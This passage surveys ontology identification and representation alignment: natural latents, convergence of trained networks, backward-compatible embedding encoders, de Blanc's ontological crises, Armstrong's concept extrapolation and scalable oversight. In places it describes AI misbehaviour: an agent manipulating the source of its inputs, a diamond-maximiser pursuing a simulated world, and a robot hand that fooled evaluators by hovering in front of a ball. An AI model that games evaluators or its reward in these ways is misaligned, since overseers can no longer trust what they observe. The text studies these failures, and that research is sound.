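Suppose Bob explains the frames with some other latent variable, and given one of its values, λ, each frame has probability p of showing a man. The frames must be independent given λ, so the probability that the first shows a man and the second doesn't is p(1 − p). This never happens, so p(1 − p) = 0, and p is either 0 or 1. Every value of Bob's variable that occurs therefore determines whether a man is present.

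Redundancy is also necessary. Bob may use either whole frame as his latent variable, because once he knows one frame, the two share no further information. For Bob's variable to determine Alice's whichever frame he uses, each frame must determine hers. So if Alice's variable is a mediator, it must be a natural latent to guarantee that Bob's determines it.

Now suppose the second frame is blurred and reveals M with only 90% accuracy. The uncertainty that remains about M after seeing it is

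−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

out of the original 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound adds the error in mediation to twice the error in redundancy, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits and promises almost nothing. A closer calculation halves this. The first frame still reveals M exactly. Given Bob's variable, the second frame says nothing more about the first, and therefore nothing more about M. So the uncertainty about M given Bob's variable can't exceed the uncertainty given the second frame, which is 0.47 bits. Bob reaches this limit if his variable is the second frame itself.

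Longer clips improve the guarantee. If the second part consists of five frames that each reveal M with 90% accuracy, with independent errors, the remaining uncertainty falls to about 0.04 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way. Grouping helps less if the errors have a common cause, such as a lamp post that looks like a man in every frame.

Their numerical example has the same kind of boundary as the one between boys and men. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. A yes-or-no category that divides a continuous quantity in two can also be almost redundant yet uncertain near the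 dividing point.

The theorem guarantees that M is a function of Bob's variable, but not that the function is simple. If Bob's variable is the whole first frame, the function that extracts M from it is a classifier for "man", which is what the engineer wanted to begin with. Real frames also share the man's jacket and the wet pavement, so M alone no longer mediates between them. Bob's variable must still determine M, because redundancy is enough for that. But it must also determine "man in a red jacket" and "man or mannequin" if both frames reveal them, so the theorem doesn't pick out the distinction that people call "man".

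### When the parts of the data change

Alice and Bob must agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how these divide into parts. Both conditions can still hold after some changes of input. Suppose Alice has small grey frames and Bob has large colour ones, which he can shrink. If Bob's variable makes his large frames independent, it also makes the shrunken ones independent, because each shrunken frame depends only on its original. If they agree on the probabilities of the small frames, Bob's variable determines anything that can be worked out from each small frame alone. A switch to a sharper camera therefore preserves a natural latent of the small frames.

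The guarantee depends on someone knowing that the frames are the right parts, so even re-encoding the video can break it. Many video formats store one frame in full and then only the differences from it. Suppose each frame consists only of the bit M. The video (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), and (0, 0) stays (0, 0). The second entry is now always 0, so the two entries are independent. If Bob treats these entries as the parts, he needs no latent variable, and nothing in his explanation has to correspond to M.

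If Alice has only a camera and Bob only a radar, they share no observations to agree on. Someone with both sensors could treat the photograph as X₁ and the radar record as X₂. If a man's presence or absence can be determined from either one, every model that fully explains the connection between them must also determine whether he is present. This requires paired photographs and radar records, which were also needed to train a radar classifier from photographs.

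### Do trained networks converge?

Trained networks might share latent variables even where no theorem guarantees it. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training data and types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) models this as one hidden space with a separate generator for each kind of data. A photograph would be g₁(x) and its caption g₂(x), where x is the hidden state of the world that generates both. Learning a representation would then mean inferring x from the data.

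Huh and colleagues based their evidence on *mutual nearest neighbours*, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar embeddings in a vision network, and for its caption, the ten other captions with the most similar embeddings in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours common to both lists. They reported that the score rose as language models became more capable.

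Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. With 1,024 pictures, the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA shared 13.5% of their ten neighbours, where chance would give about 1%. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only one other car near it, so that car is a neighbour in both networks. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision network is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make.

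The measure itself causes some of this drop. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 15 million lie much closer than the ten nearest in a collection of 1,024, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues found that the score stays stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. But two vision networks, or two language models, shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the stricter test alone doesn't explain why the overlap between pictures and text is so low.

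Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the original trend, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. Longer captions raised agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so short captions only partly explain the weak agreement. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

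This contrast is less sharp in their results for ImageNet photographs. They ranked all pairs of pictures by distance and compared the rankings between models. Across categories, agreement between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. Within categories, it was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision networks. These comparisons use different baselines, but they don't show a clear break between coarse and fine structure.

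Other measures compare the whole pattern of distances or similarities at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such measures can rise with network size even if the networks share nothing, because long embeddings of a limited number of pictures resemble each other by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers allow 768 comparisons, so at least one score is likely to be high by chance.

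To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recorded the best score after each shuffle. They set the new zero at τ, the level that only 5% of these scores exceeded. A score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. With τ = 0.20, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.125. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for *centred kernel alignment*, the most widely used whole-pattern measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall pattern.

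Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of that conclusion. They found that the drop can come from the correction, because the correction takes the highest score over all the layers. For one family of language models, it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. So it remains open whether the overall pattern converges.

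*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to test the overall pattern without using distances. The researchers linked all the items into the shortest possible network, a *minimum spanning tree*, and counted the connections two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size, which they interpreted as convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. But every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the shared connections, so the count is mostly another measure of shared neighbours.

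The results on distances are more informative. You et al. weighted each shared connection less the more its length differed between the two models. As they made this requirement stricter, the score fell and its growth with model size flattened. A stricter requirement can only lower the weights, so some fall was inevitable. The flattening suggests that larger models match each other more closely in which items they relate than in how far apart they place them.

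*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. A shared hidden reality is one candidate. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Similar training data could produce this agreement without any deeper common structure.

### Translating embeddings without pairs

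If two networks' embeddings form the same shape, it might be possible to align them without knowing which items correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text. Its program, vec2vec, received a million embeddings from each of two models, with each model embedding different texts. It converts both kinds of embedding into a common space and from there into either model's format.

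A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and training adjusts vec2vec until that network can no longer tell them apart. An embedding translated into the other format and back must end up close to the original. The similarities among translated embeddings must also match those among the originals. When Jha and colleagues removed either of the last two requirements, the translations matched the right texts no better than chance.

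The tests used texts that vec2vec had not trained on. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, measured how close each translation came to the real embedding of the same text. A second measure was how often the real embedding was closer to the translation than any of the other 8,191 embeddings in the group. For translations from the model GTE to GTR, the average cosine was 0.75, and the real embedding was the closest 91% of the time. Without translation, the cosine was 0.04, and the real embedding was almost never the closest.

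This is strong evidence that the two sets of embeddings have similar shapes. If both were perfectly round clouds, any rotation of one would fit the other equally well, as with h and b, and the program could not have found the right rotation. However, training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. With 10,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, only 1% of the matches were right, but with 50,000, 81% were. Some of the best results are less impressive than they look, because GTE, E5 and Stella build on the same earlier network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without any translation.

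A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task. All of these translations are between embeddings of text, even those involving CLIP, a model trained partly on images that Jha and colleagues included. Translations into CLIP's space found the right text between 0% and 35% of the time. The results therefore don't show that one can match photographs with radar records, or even with captions, without paired examples.

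### Similar geometry and different categories

Two networks can have identical embeddings and still apply different categories. Suppose both place the same 100 pictures of males evenly along a line from youngest to oldest. If one network's last step classifies everyone after the fortieth picture as a man, and the other's does so only after the sixtieth, they disagree about 20 pictures, even though every picture has the same neighbours at the same distances in both networks.

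Two networks can also agree on a category even if they place different pictures close together. The ten pictures nearest to a picture of a man in one network and the ten nearest in another could show twenty different men. The overlap would be zero, but a program that copies the label of the nearest picture would answer "man" in both cases. The fall to 0.8% in Koepke and colleagues' test is therefore compatible with good agreement on a broad category. It is more worrying for distinguishing men from mannequins, where small differences matter.

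A philosophical objection applies even if the geometry matches perfectly. Suppose an internal state of a network occurs when the camera faces either a man or a mannequin at dusk. The state might represent "man" and be mistaken at dusk, or it might represent "man, or mannequin at dusk" and never be mistaken. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance, including those behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, cannot resolve it. These methods record which states and inputs occur together, and that record is the same under both interpretations. The paper proposes studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. For this network, that might mean finding out whether a car using it brakes for the mannequin and whether the network corrects itself after a closer look.

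Jha and colleagues' experiments with medical records show the gap between geometry and categories. The researchers translated the embeddings of 8,192 records and found the ten disease descriptions closest to each translated embedding. They counted a record as a success if at least one of the ten was correct.

| Translation | Average cosine | Right record matched | Correct disease among ten | Same test with real embeddings from the target model |
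|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | 0.82 | 1% | 9% | 97% |
| GTE to Stella | 0.85 | 100% | 68% | 96% |

In the translation from GTR to E5, the translated vectors had high cosine similarity to the correct ones, but almost none were matched correctly. E5's embeddings probably all point in similar directions, so a vector can be close to the right one and even closer to many wrong ones. In the translation from GTE to Stella, every record matched its counterpart, but the disease labels were right much less often than with Stella's own embeddings, and less often even than with untranslated GTE embeddings, which scored 83%. A translated record can be closer to its counterpart than to any other record and still have moved relative to the disease descriptions, so engineers who want to keep categories consistent across such a translation have to test the labels as well as the matches.

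## Keeping stored examples and goals valid when the model is replaced

A photo archive's search program usually stores an embedding of every picture, along with a threshold for how similar two embeddings must be to count as a match. Suppose the owners install a better *encoder*, the network that computes the embeddings. The new encoder gives the same picture a different embedding, often with a different number of coordinates, so comparing new embeddings with the stored ones produces meaningless results.

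One remedy is *backfilling*, or running the new encoder on the whole archive. *VIBRA* (Yang, Liu and Zhao, 2026) reports that this takes hundreds of hours on graphics processors for billions of items, and that owners who have kept only the embeddings can't do it at all. These owners can still get paired embeddings by running both encoders on the same training pictures, so they don't need a method that translates between embedding spaces without pairs. Most researchers therefore look for a new encoder whose embeddings work with the old ones from the start.

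### Training a new encoder to fit the old one

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, define what such an encoder has to achieve. Under their strict condition, the new embedding of a picture must be at least as close to the old embeddings of its own class as the picture's old embedding was, and at least as far from those of other classes. Nobody can check every pair in a large archive, so they also give a practical test,

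M(new, old) > M(old, old),

where M(a, b) is the accuracy of a search in which encoder a processes the queries and encoder b has processed the archive. The test compares totals. If the old encoder finds the right picture in 800 of 1,000 searches and the new one in 820, the new one passes, even if it fails in 50 searches where the old one succeeded.

The obvious training method penalises the distance between the old and new embeddings of each picture, but Shen and colleagues found that the resulting encoder failed the practical test. Their own method, *backward-compatible training*, reuses the old network's last step, the classifier that turns an embedding into a label. Training minimises

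L(w_new, φ) + λ L(w_old, φ).

Here φ is the new encoder, w_new is its own classifier, w_old is the fixed old classifier, and λ is the weight of the second term. Each L is the sum of −ln p over the training pictures, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. If the old classifier gives "man" a probability of 0.9 for the new embedding of a picture of a man, the picture adds 0.11λ to the second term. At a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.61λ.

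This constrains the new encoder less than copying the old embeddings would. Suppose the old classifier uses only the first coordinate, which is positive for men. The new encoder can then use the second coordinate to separate bearded men from clean-shaven ones without penalty. For classes that the old classifier was not trained on, Shen and colleagues create a stand-in by averaging the old embeddings of each class's pictures.

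They tested the method on faces, training on 1.7 million pictures of 59,000 celebrities and searching about 130,000 pictures of 3,531 other people. They report that the new encoders were compatible with the old ones, with minimal loss of accuracy. An independently trained encoder with full backfilling sets the upper limit on accuracy, because it doesn't have to accommodate the old embeddings.

### What compatibility costs

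The loss of accuracy comes from the old encoder's mistakes. If it placed men and mannequins close together, a new encoder that has to match those positions will also keep them close, even if it could otherwise separate them. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) describes a way to loosen this constraint by shifting the old class centres before the new encoder trains against them, in directions that should help it tell the classes apart. The shifts have to be small enough that the stored embeddings remain usable.

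Yang and colleagues describe this drawback more precisely for searches that match photographs with captions. Many methods leave the new encoder unchanged and convert its query embeddings into those of the old encoder, so in effect they aim to pass the map test. If the conversion is perfect, the search returns exactly the old results, including every confident mistake. An imperfect conversion may do slightly better or worse, but it isn't trained to favour relevant items that the old encoder missed.

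VIBRA instead trains on which captions are relevant to a photograph. It also averages the query embeddings of the new encoder, the old encoder and a third encoder that is available only during training. An example with two encoders shows why averaging can correct mistakes. Suppose the right caption for a photograph is "a man beside a bus". The table gives that caption's score minus the score of each wrong caption, so a negative number means the wrong caption scores higher.

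| Query from | "a mannequin beside a bus" | "a man beside a van" |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second encoder | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each encoder alone picks a wrong caption, but their average picks the right one. If both had scored the mannequin caption above the right one, every weighted average would have done so too. Yang and colleagues prove that averaging raises the smallest gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's above the encoders' mean exactly when the encoders don't share the same highest-scoring wrong answer. The benefit also shrinks as the encoders' errors become more correlated. By their formula, averaging two equally noisy encoders reduces the noise variance by 50% if the errors are uncorrelated, 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and only 5% at 0.9.

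Finally, VIBRA adjusts the new encoder to approximate the three-way average by itself, so that each search runs only one encoder. Yang and colleagues tested five upgrades on five collections. On average, the right item came first 6.5 percentage points more often than with the old encoder, and in the best case 18.0 points more often. VIBRA also scored an average of 2.3 points higher than a method that runs two encoders for every search.

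Even so, no query can separate two pictures to which the old encoder gave the same embedding. For those, the owners still need backfilling.

*Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) describes a method that never re-encodes the archive. When a new encoder has a larger output space, the queries need only a fixed linear correction. But engineers have to choose this type of embedding when they first build the archive.

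### Stored thresholds and half-converted archives

Replacing the encoder can make a stored threshold wrong even if searches still rank the pictures correctly. Suppose that with the old encoder, two pictures of the same man score about 0.8 and pictures of different men about 0.4, so the archive accepts matches above 0.6. With new queries and old stored embeddings, the scores might be 0.5 and 0.2. The right man still ranks first, but the archive rejects him. When Shen and colleagues tested whether two sets of pictures showed the same person, they measured how many true matches the system accepted at a fixed false-match rate of one in 10,000. This allows a different threshold for each pair of encoders, so their tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

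The problem becomes harder if the owners re-encode the archive gradually, which compatible embeddings make possible. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) presents this as a main benefit of compatibility, because the new encoder improves searches immediately and the owners can replace the old embeddings later. One experiment in *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) orders the pictures and re-encodes only the first part. The archive then holds both old and new embeddings, which may score differently. If the wrong man scores 0.55 with a new embedding and the right man scores 0.5 with an old one, the search ranks the wrong man first.

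Calibrating each encoder version's scores separately, so that a given score means the same thing for both, can improve search quality over the course of re-encoding. *RELAY* (2026) reports that it did so for 33 of 39 combinations of method and upgrade. RELAY's own method trains the query encoder first, then uses it throughout a single re-encoding of the archive. At the end, its rate of ranking the right item first is within 0.97 percentage points of the rate for joint training.

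### When a goal uses the old model's states

An archive that has kept its pictures can always backfill by re-encoding them with the new model, but a goal defined by the states of an old world model has no original to re-encode. Suppose a robot's model describes a building as a set of rooms, and its goal gives each room a value. If the robot learns a better model that divides the building into different rooms, the goal includes no values for the new rooms.

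*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. De Blanc's agents have a *utility function*, which assigns each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. He objects to avoiding the crisis by defining utility on the agent's sensory inputs, which keep their format when the model changes. He argues that people who build agents care about the world outside, and that an agent with a goal defined on its inputs might manipulate their source instead of changing the world.

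His alternative is to translate each new state into old ones. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The method looks for a matrix φ that turns a new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a matrix ψ that does the reverse. It chooses them to satisfy these conditions as closely as possible:

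- ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ. Translating a new state into old ones, taking action x in the old model and translating back should give the new model's prediction.
- φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ. The new model should be able to imitate the old one in the same way.
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀. Matching states should produce the same observations.

De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and adds up the results. A program starts from random matrices and repeatedly makes small changes that lower the total. The utility of a new state s is then the expected utility of the old state it corresponds to, U₁(s) = Σ φ(r, s)U₀(r), where φ(r, s) is the probability that s corresponds to old state r. This is a probabilistic version of the composed rule f(p(x)).

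### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best φ from ten runs was as follows, where each column gives the old cells that correspond to one new cell.

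| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The two models match only roughly. Suppose the agent steps left from new cell 3. The new model predicts with certainty that it will arrive in new cell 2. When the prediction is made through the old model, φ first splits new cell 3 about equally between old cells 2 and 3. The step left moves these to old cells 1 and 2, with a probability of 0.496 on old cell 2. De Blanc's ψ maps old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715, so the translated prediction gives the correct cell a probability of only 0.496 × 0.715, or about 0.35.

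The translation is less obvious if the goal was to stand in the third of the four cells. That cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the longer corridor those are different cells. The new utilities are 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent goes to the fourth cell. If the programmers chose the old cell because it was two steps from the door on the left, the agent ends up one cell too far to the right. The matrices don't record the programmers' reason, and the goal doesn't affect the choice of φ.

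In other cases the method has no basis for choosing between maps. Suppose two rooms look the same, and the only action moves the agent to the other room. The agent wants to be in the first room, and its new model also has two such rooms. Mapping the rooms in order satisfies every condition perfectly, but so does swapping them, and the two maps give opposite goals. Even in the corridor, different random starts led to several *local optima*, maps that no small change improves but that may not be the best.

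De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. Two models with a million states each would need a φ with 10¹² entries. He also assumes that both models have the same observations and actions, and leaves replacing sensors as an open problem. His method therefore applies when a system reorganises its model of the world but keeps the same camera, not when a radar replaces the camera.

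### Carbon atoms and protons

The standard example in work on ontology identification is a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. In the machine's model, every atom is a basic object with a type, and carbon is type 6. Then the machine learns that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons, and its best model no longer contains any basic objects of type 6.

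If the machine can consider only worlds made of basic atoms, its simplest explanation of the new experiments might be an enormous computer, built from those atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the machine's sensors. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside that computer.

If the machine can also consider nuclear worlds, its goal function counts zero diamonds in them because it finds no type-6 objects there. Suppose the machine is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a nuclear world. One plan would produce a million real diamonds in that world and none in a world of basic atoms. Another would produce a single diamond, and only in a world of basic atoms. The machine chooses the second plan because its expected value is one millionth of a diamond, while the first plan's is zero.

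The programmers presumably want "carbon" to become "a nucleus with six protons". That includes both carbon-12, which has six neutrons, and carbon-14, which has eight. Both form the same chemical bonds, so both fit the old definition, but carbon-14 is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen. The programmers never decided whether carbon-14 should count as carbon, because they didn't know that carbon atoms could differ in this way.

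The difficulty can arise without new physics. A machine that reorganises its model to save memory might store carbon under another number or spread the information over many variables. The goal function would then fail even though the machine's beliefs about carbon hadn't changed. In this case the right translation exists, and the programmers only have to find it.

One proposal defines diamond as whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds, but those causes also include the light that reached the camera and the pressure deep in the Earth that formed the stones. Another proposal has the machine ask its programmers whenever the translation is unclear, which seems sensible if it can still identify them. If its definition of a programmer also relies on basic atoms, the same discovery undermines both definitions.

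### Several extensions of one category

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, studies how a system can detect that a category has more than one possible successor. He uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the features behind a goal or category stop working in a new model. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the category to the new model.

Armstrong describes a model by a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model applies, and a probability distribution Q that relates the features. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume, temperature and amount. The environments might be ordinary laboratory conditions, and Q would express the ideal gas law. A better model might add the size of the molecules, which differs between gases. A map q then takes each new environment to an old one by dropping the extra feature.

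An extension of an old reward R to the new model is any function R* with R*(e) = R(q(e)) wherever q applies. The equation does not constrain R* elsewhere. The reward splinters if several natural extensions agree on the old environments and disagree on the new ones. Requiring the extensions to be natural excludes rules like grue. Otherwise, an extension could treat one particular object as an exception, and almost every new model would count as splintering the reward.

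The podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from AXRP, gives an example. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It is later given pictures of smiling people labelled "sad" and unsmiling people labelled "happy". Four yes-or-no rules fit the training pictures: the person smiles, the word is "happy", both, or at least one of them. If the system learns a numerical score instead, infinitely many scores fit. Let s be 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 for the word "happy" and 0 otherwise. Any score a·s + b·w with a + b = 1 gives 1 to every happy training picture and 0 to every sad one. One such score, with a = 2 and b = −1, rates a smiling person labelled "sad" twice as high as a smiling person labelled "happy".

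Armstrong's group built a benchmark on this task. The system has to notice that the features no longer occur together and produce several candidate rules instead of silently choosing one. Someone who sees the candidates can then show which rule they meant by labelling an image that contains both a smiling person and the word "sad".

The number of candidate rules depends on how finely the features are divided. In another of Armstrong's examples, each training picture shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a system could sort the pictures equally well by any curve of either digit. Armstrong's group found that unlabelled pictures can show which features matter. If many of them contain a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the system should consider the top and bottom digits separately. Two of the four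 possible combinations then have no labels, so 2² = 4 rules fit the training pictures. If the left and right halves of both digits also vary separately, 14 of the 16 combinations have no labels, and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit. A person can't choose from a list that long, so the system has to select a few candidates, and the result depends on how it selects them.

A shortlist of plausible rules for "man" may be enough for the self-driving car, even if it can't tell which rule is correct. The car could brake whenever any rule on the list applies to the figure ahead. It would sometimes brake for a mannequin, which usually does little harm, but if the list included too many unlikely rules, the car would brake so often that it would hardly move.

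Armstrong places these cases on a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a new theory of physics. A disadvantage of treating them together is that it mixes distribution shift with changes to the variables themselves. More varied training pictures would help a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, but they wouldn't determine how the diamond machine should treat neutrons.

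He doesn't claim that a good extension always exists. Temperature, for example, has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth. He counts extending "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, although the result conflicts with what its writers intended. His formalism can produce toy problems in which extrapolation works and others in which it fails, and he thinks its prospects are mainly a question for experiments.

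### The argument against full automation

The essay *implications of automated ontology identification* assumes that a program can find people's categories inside a trained network, and tries to derive an absurd conclusion from that assumption.

In its main example, a network predicts what a vault's cameras will show if someone carries out a plan. A second program, the *reporter*, reads the network's internal calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can supply correct answers only for an easy set of cases, such as plans that use a single piece of machinery. The argument runs as follows:

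1. The program must be safe. The reporters it finds never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though they may wrongly answer "no".
2. It must also be useful, so each reporter answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.
3. Those new answers are certainly right, so one can add them to the easy set and run the program again.
4. As long as some cases remain, one can always find a network whose calculations contain enough information for another round. The process can therefore stop only when it has answered every case correctly.
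5. Some of those cases are so strange that people would have to revise their categories to describe them, and how they would revise them depends on what they value.
6. The original examples were all plain factual questions, which contained no information about anyone's values.
7. The program would therefore have produced that information from nothing, so no such program can exist.

The essay presents the last steps informally and doesn't claim to be a proof. The most direct reply concerns the fifth premise. The essay's definitions cover only cases where the question has a definite answer. They exclude, for example, the case where someone grinds the diamond to dust and it may be unclear whether the diamond is still in the vault. Without such cases, reaching the end of the process requires no knowledge of values. If they are included, the fourth premise becomes very hard to believe, so an absurd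 conclusion isn't surprising.

The fourth premise also has a gap. One commenter describes a program that decides whether essays are about astrology, with an easy set limited to short essays. In each round, the program learns to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It solves new cases every round without making a mistake, but even after infinitely many rounds it has learned only to ignore trailing spaces. A reply defending the essay accepts this and suggests requiring each round to solve a fixed share of the remaining cases. At 10% per round, about 0.5% of the cases would remain after 50 rounds, but this requirement assumes much more about what the program can do.

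Several commenters object to the repetition because a program's own answers can't give it evidence that wasn't already in its examples and starting assumptions. The essay's defence is that the rounds might only be steps in working out what the first examples implied. This is a fair answer, but it makes the repetition unimportant, and the question becomes how far the examples and assumptions determine the answers in new cases.

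A simpler argument is that many rules fit the same examples. Suppose two communities agree on how to label every small boy and old man but disagree about a youth of seventeen. A program that has only the shared labels and must never wrongly answer "man" has to answer "no" for the youth, unless its starting assumptions already exclude one of the communities. The impossibility comes from demanding certainty. Ordinary classifiers are allowed to make mistakes, so the argument doesn't rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, contrary to the objection from the essay's side.

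Relaxing the demand brings back the problem of errors accumulating as labels are added. If each added label independently has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 added labels are all correct is about 38%. One could accept a label only when several separately trained reporters agree, but reporters trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes.

A program could also stop when its examples don't settle a case. If every pilot in the examples is either both licensed and experienced or neither, the program could refuse to judge an experienced pilot without a licence. Defenders of the essay's view reply that deciding when to stop also requires values, and give the example of a plan that turns something into its exact mirror image. A mirrored diamond is as good as the original, but a mirrored dog would look healthy and then starve because its body couldn't digest ordinary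 food. A program that had learned to accept changes of position for both wouldn't detect that mirroring is harmless only for the diamond.

The program could still decline to answer in both cases. It would then reject some good plans, but it wouldn't approve the one that kills the dog. This works only if the program detects that the change is unfamiliar, which no method can guarantee for every change. The argument is a good reason to doubt any promise to extend categories indefinitely and without error from a narrow set of examples. It doesn't rule out a program that extends them a short way and asks people about the rest.

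### Translating a person's features into a model's

People who answer such questions can also be wrong about what they are looking at. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watched a video in which the hand was only in front of the ball, believed that it had grasped the ball, and gave it a good rating. A system trained on these ratings alone learns to put its hand in front of the ball. If it also had information about what the evaluators believed, it could infer that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

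Lang and Forré represent a person's ontology as a list of features. For each course of events ξ, the vector λ(ξ) gives the actual strength of every feature, and the vector R gives the value the person puts on each feature. The true value of the events is the sum of the products, ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩. The person sees only an observation o and forms a belief ε(o) about the strengths, so they rate the events as ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

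If the system knows the beliefs and the ratings, it can try to solve for R. Suppose the features are "a man is safe" and "a mannequin is undamaged", and the evaluator watches through the small grey camera. Every upright blur produces the belief (0.5, 0.5). From a rating of 5, the system can infer only that the values of the two features add up to 10, so they could be 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. If a sharp picture then produces the belief (1, 0) and a rating of 10, the system can infer that the values are 10 and 0. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the beliefs from the observations.

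Engineers don't know a person's real list of features, so Lang and Forré ask when another list can replace it. They show that it can if a linear map L, which they relate to a *morphism* between the two belief models, translates the substitute features into the person's, for both the actual strengths and the beliefs. For example, the person's features might be "man" and "car", while the system's are "walking man", "seated man" and "car". L then adds "walking man" and "seated man" to get "man". If the person assigns −10 to hitting a man and −2 to hitting a car, the matching values for the system are −10 for a walking man, −10 for a seated man and −2 for a car.

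This is the same calculation as de Blanc's, since his φ is also a matrix that turns new descriptions into old ones, but here nobody has to find L. If the substitute list is rich enough for a translation to exist, and the observations are varied enough to remove the ambiguity, the system can calculate the values of its own features directly from the ratings.

A linear translation doesn't always exist. Suppose the person's category is "policeman", and the system has the features "man" and "police uniform". A man without the uniform isn't a policeman, and neither is a uniform on a hanger, so both features must have a weight of zero. But then a man in uniform also scores zero. The system would need a separate feature for the combination.

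Lang and Forré suggest taking the substitute features from large trained networks. They point to *sparse autoencoders*, programs that also use a linear map to translate a network's internal numbers into features people can interpret. Their paper is theoretical, and the proposal is preliminary. The engineers would still need a model of what evaluators believe when they see each observation, including the mistaken belief that the hand has grasped the ball.
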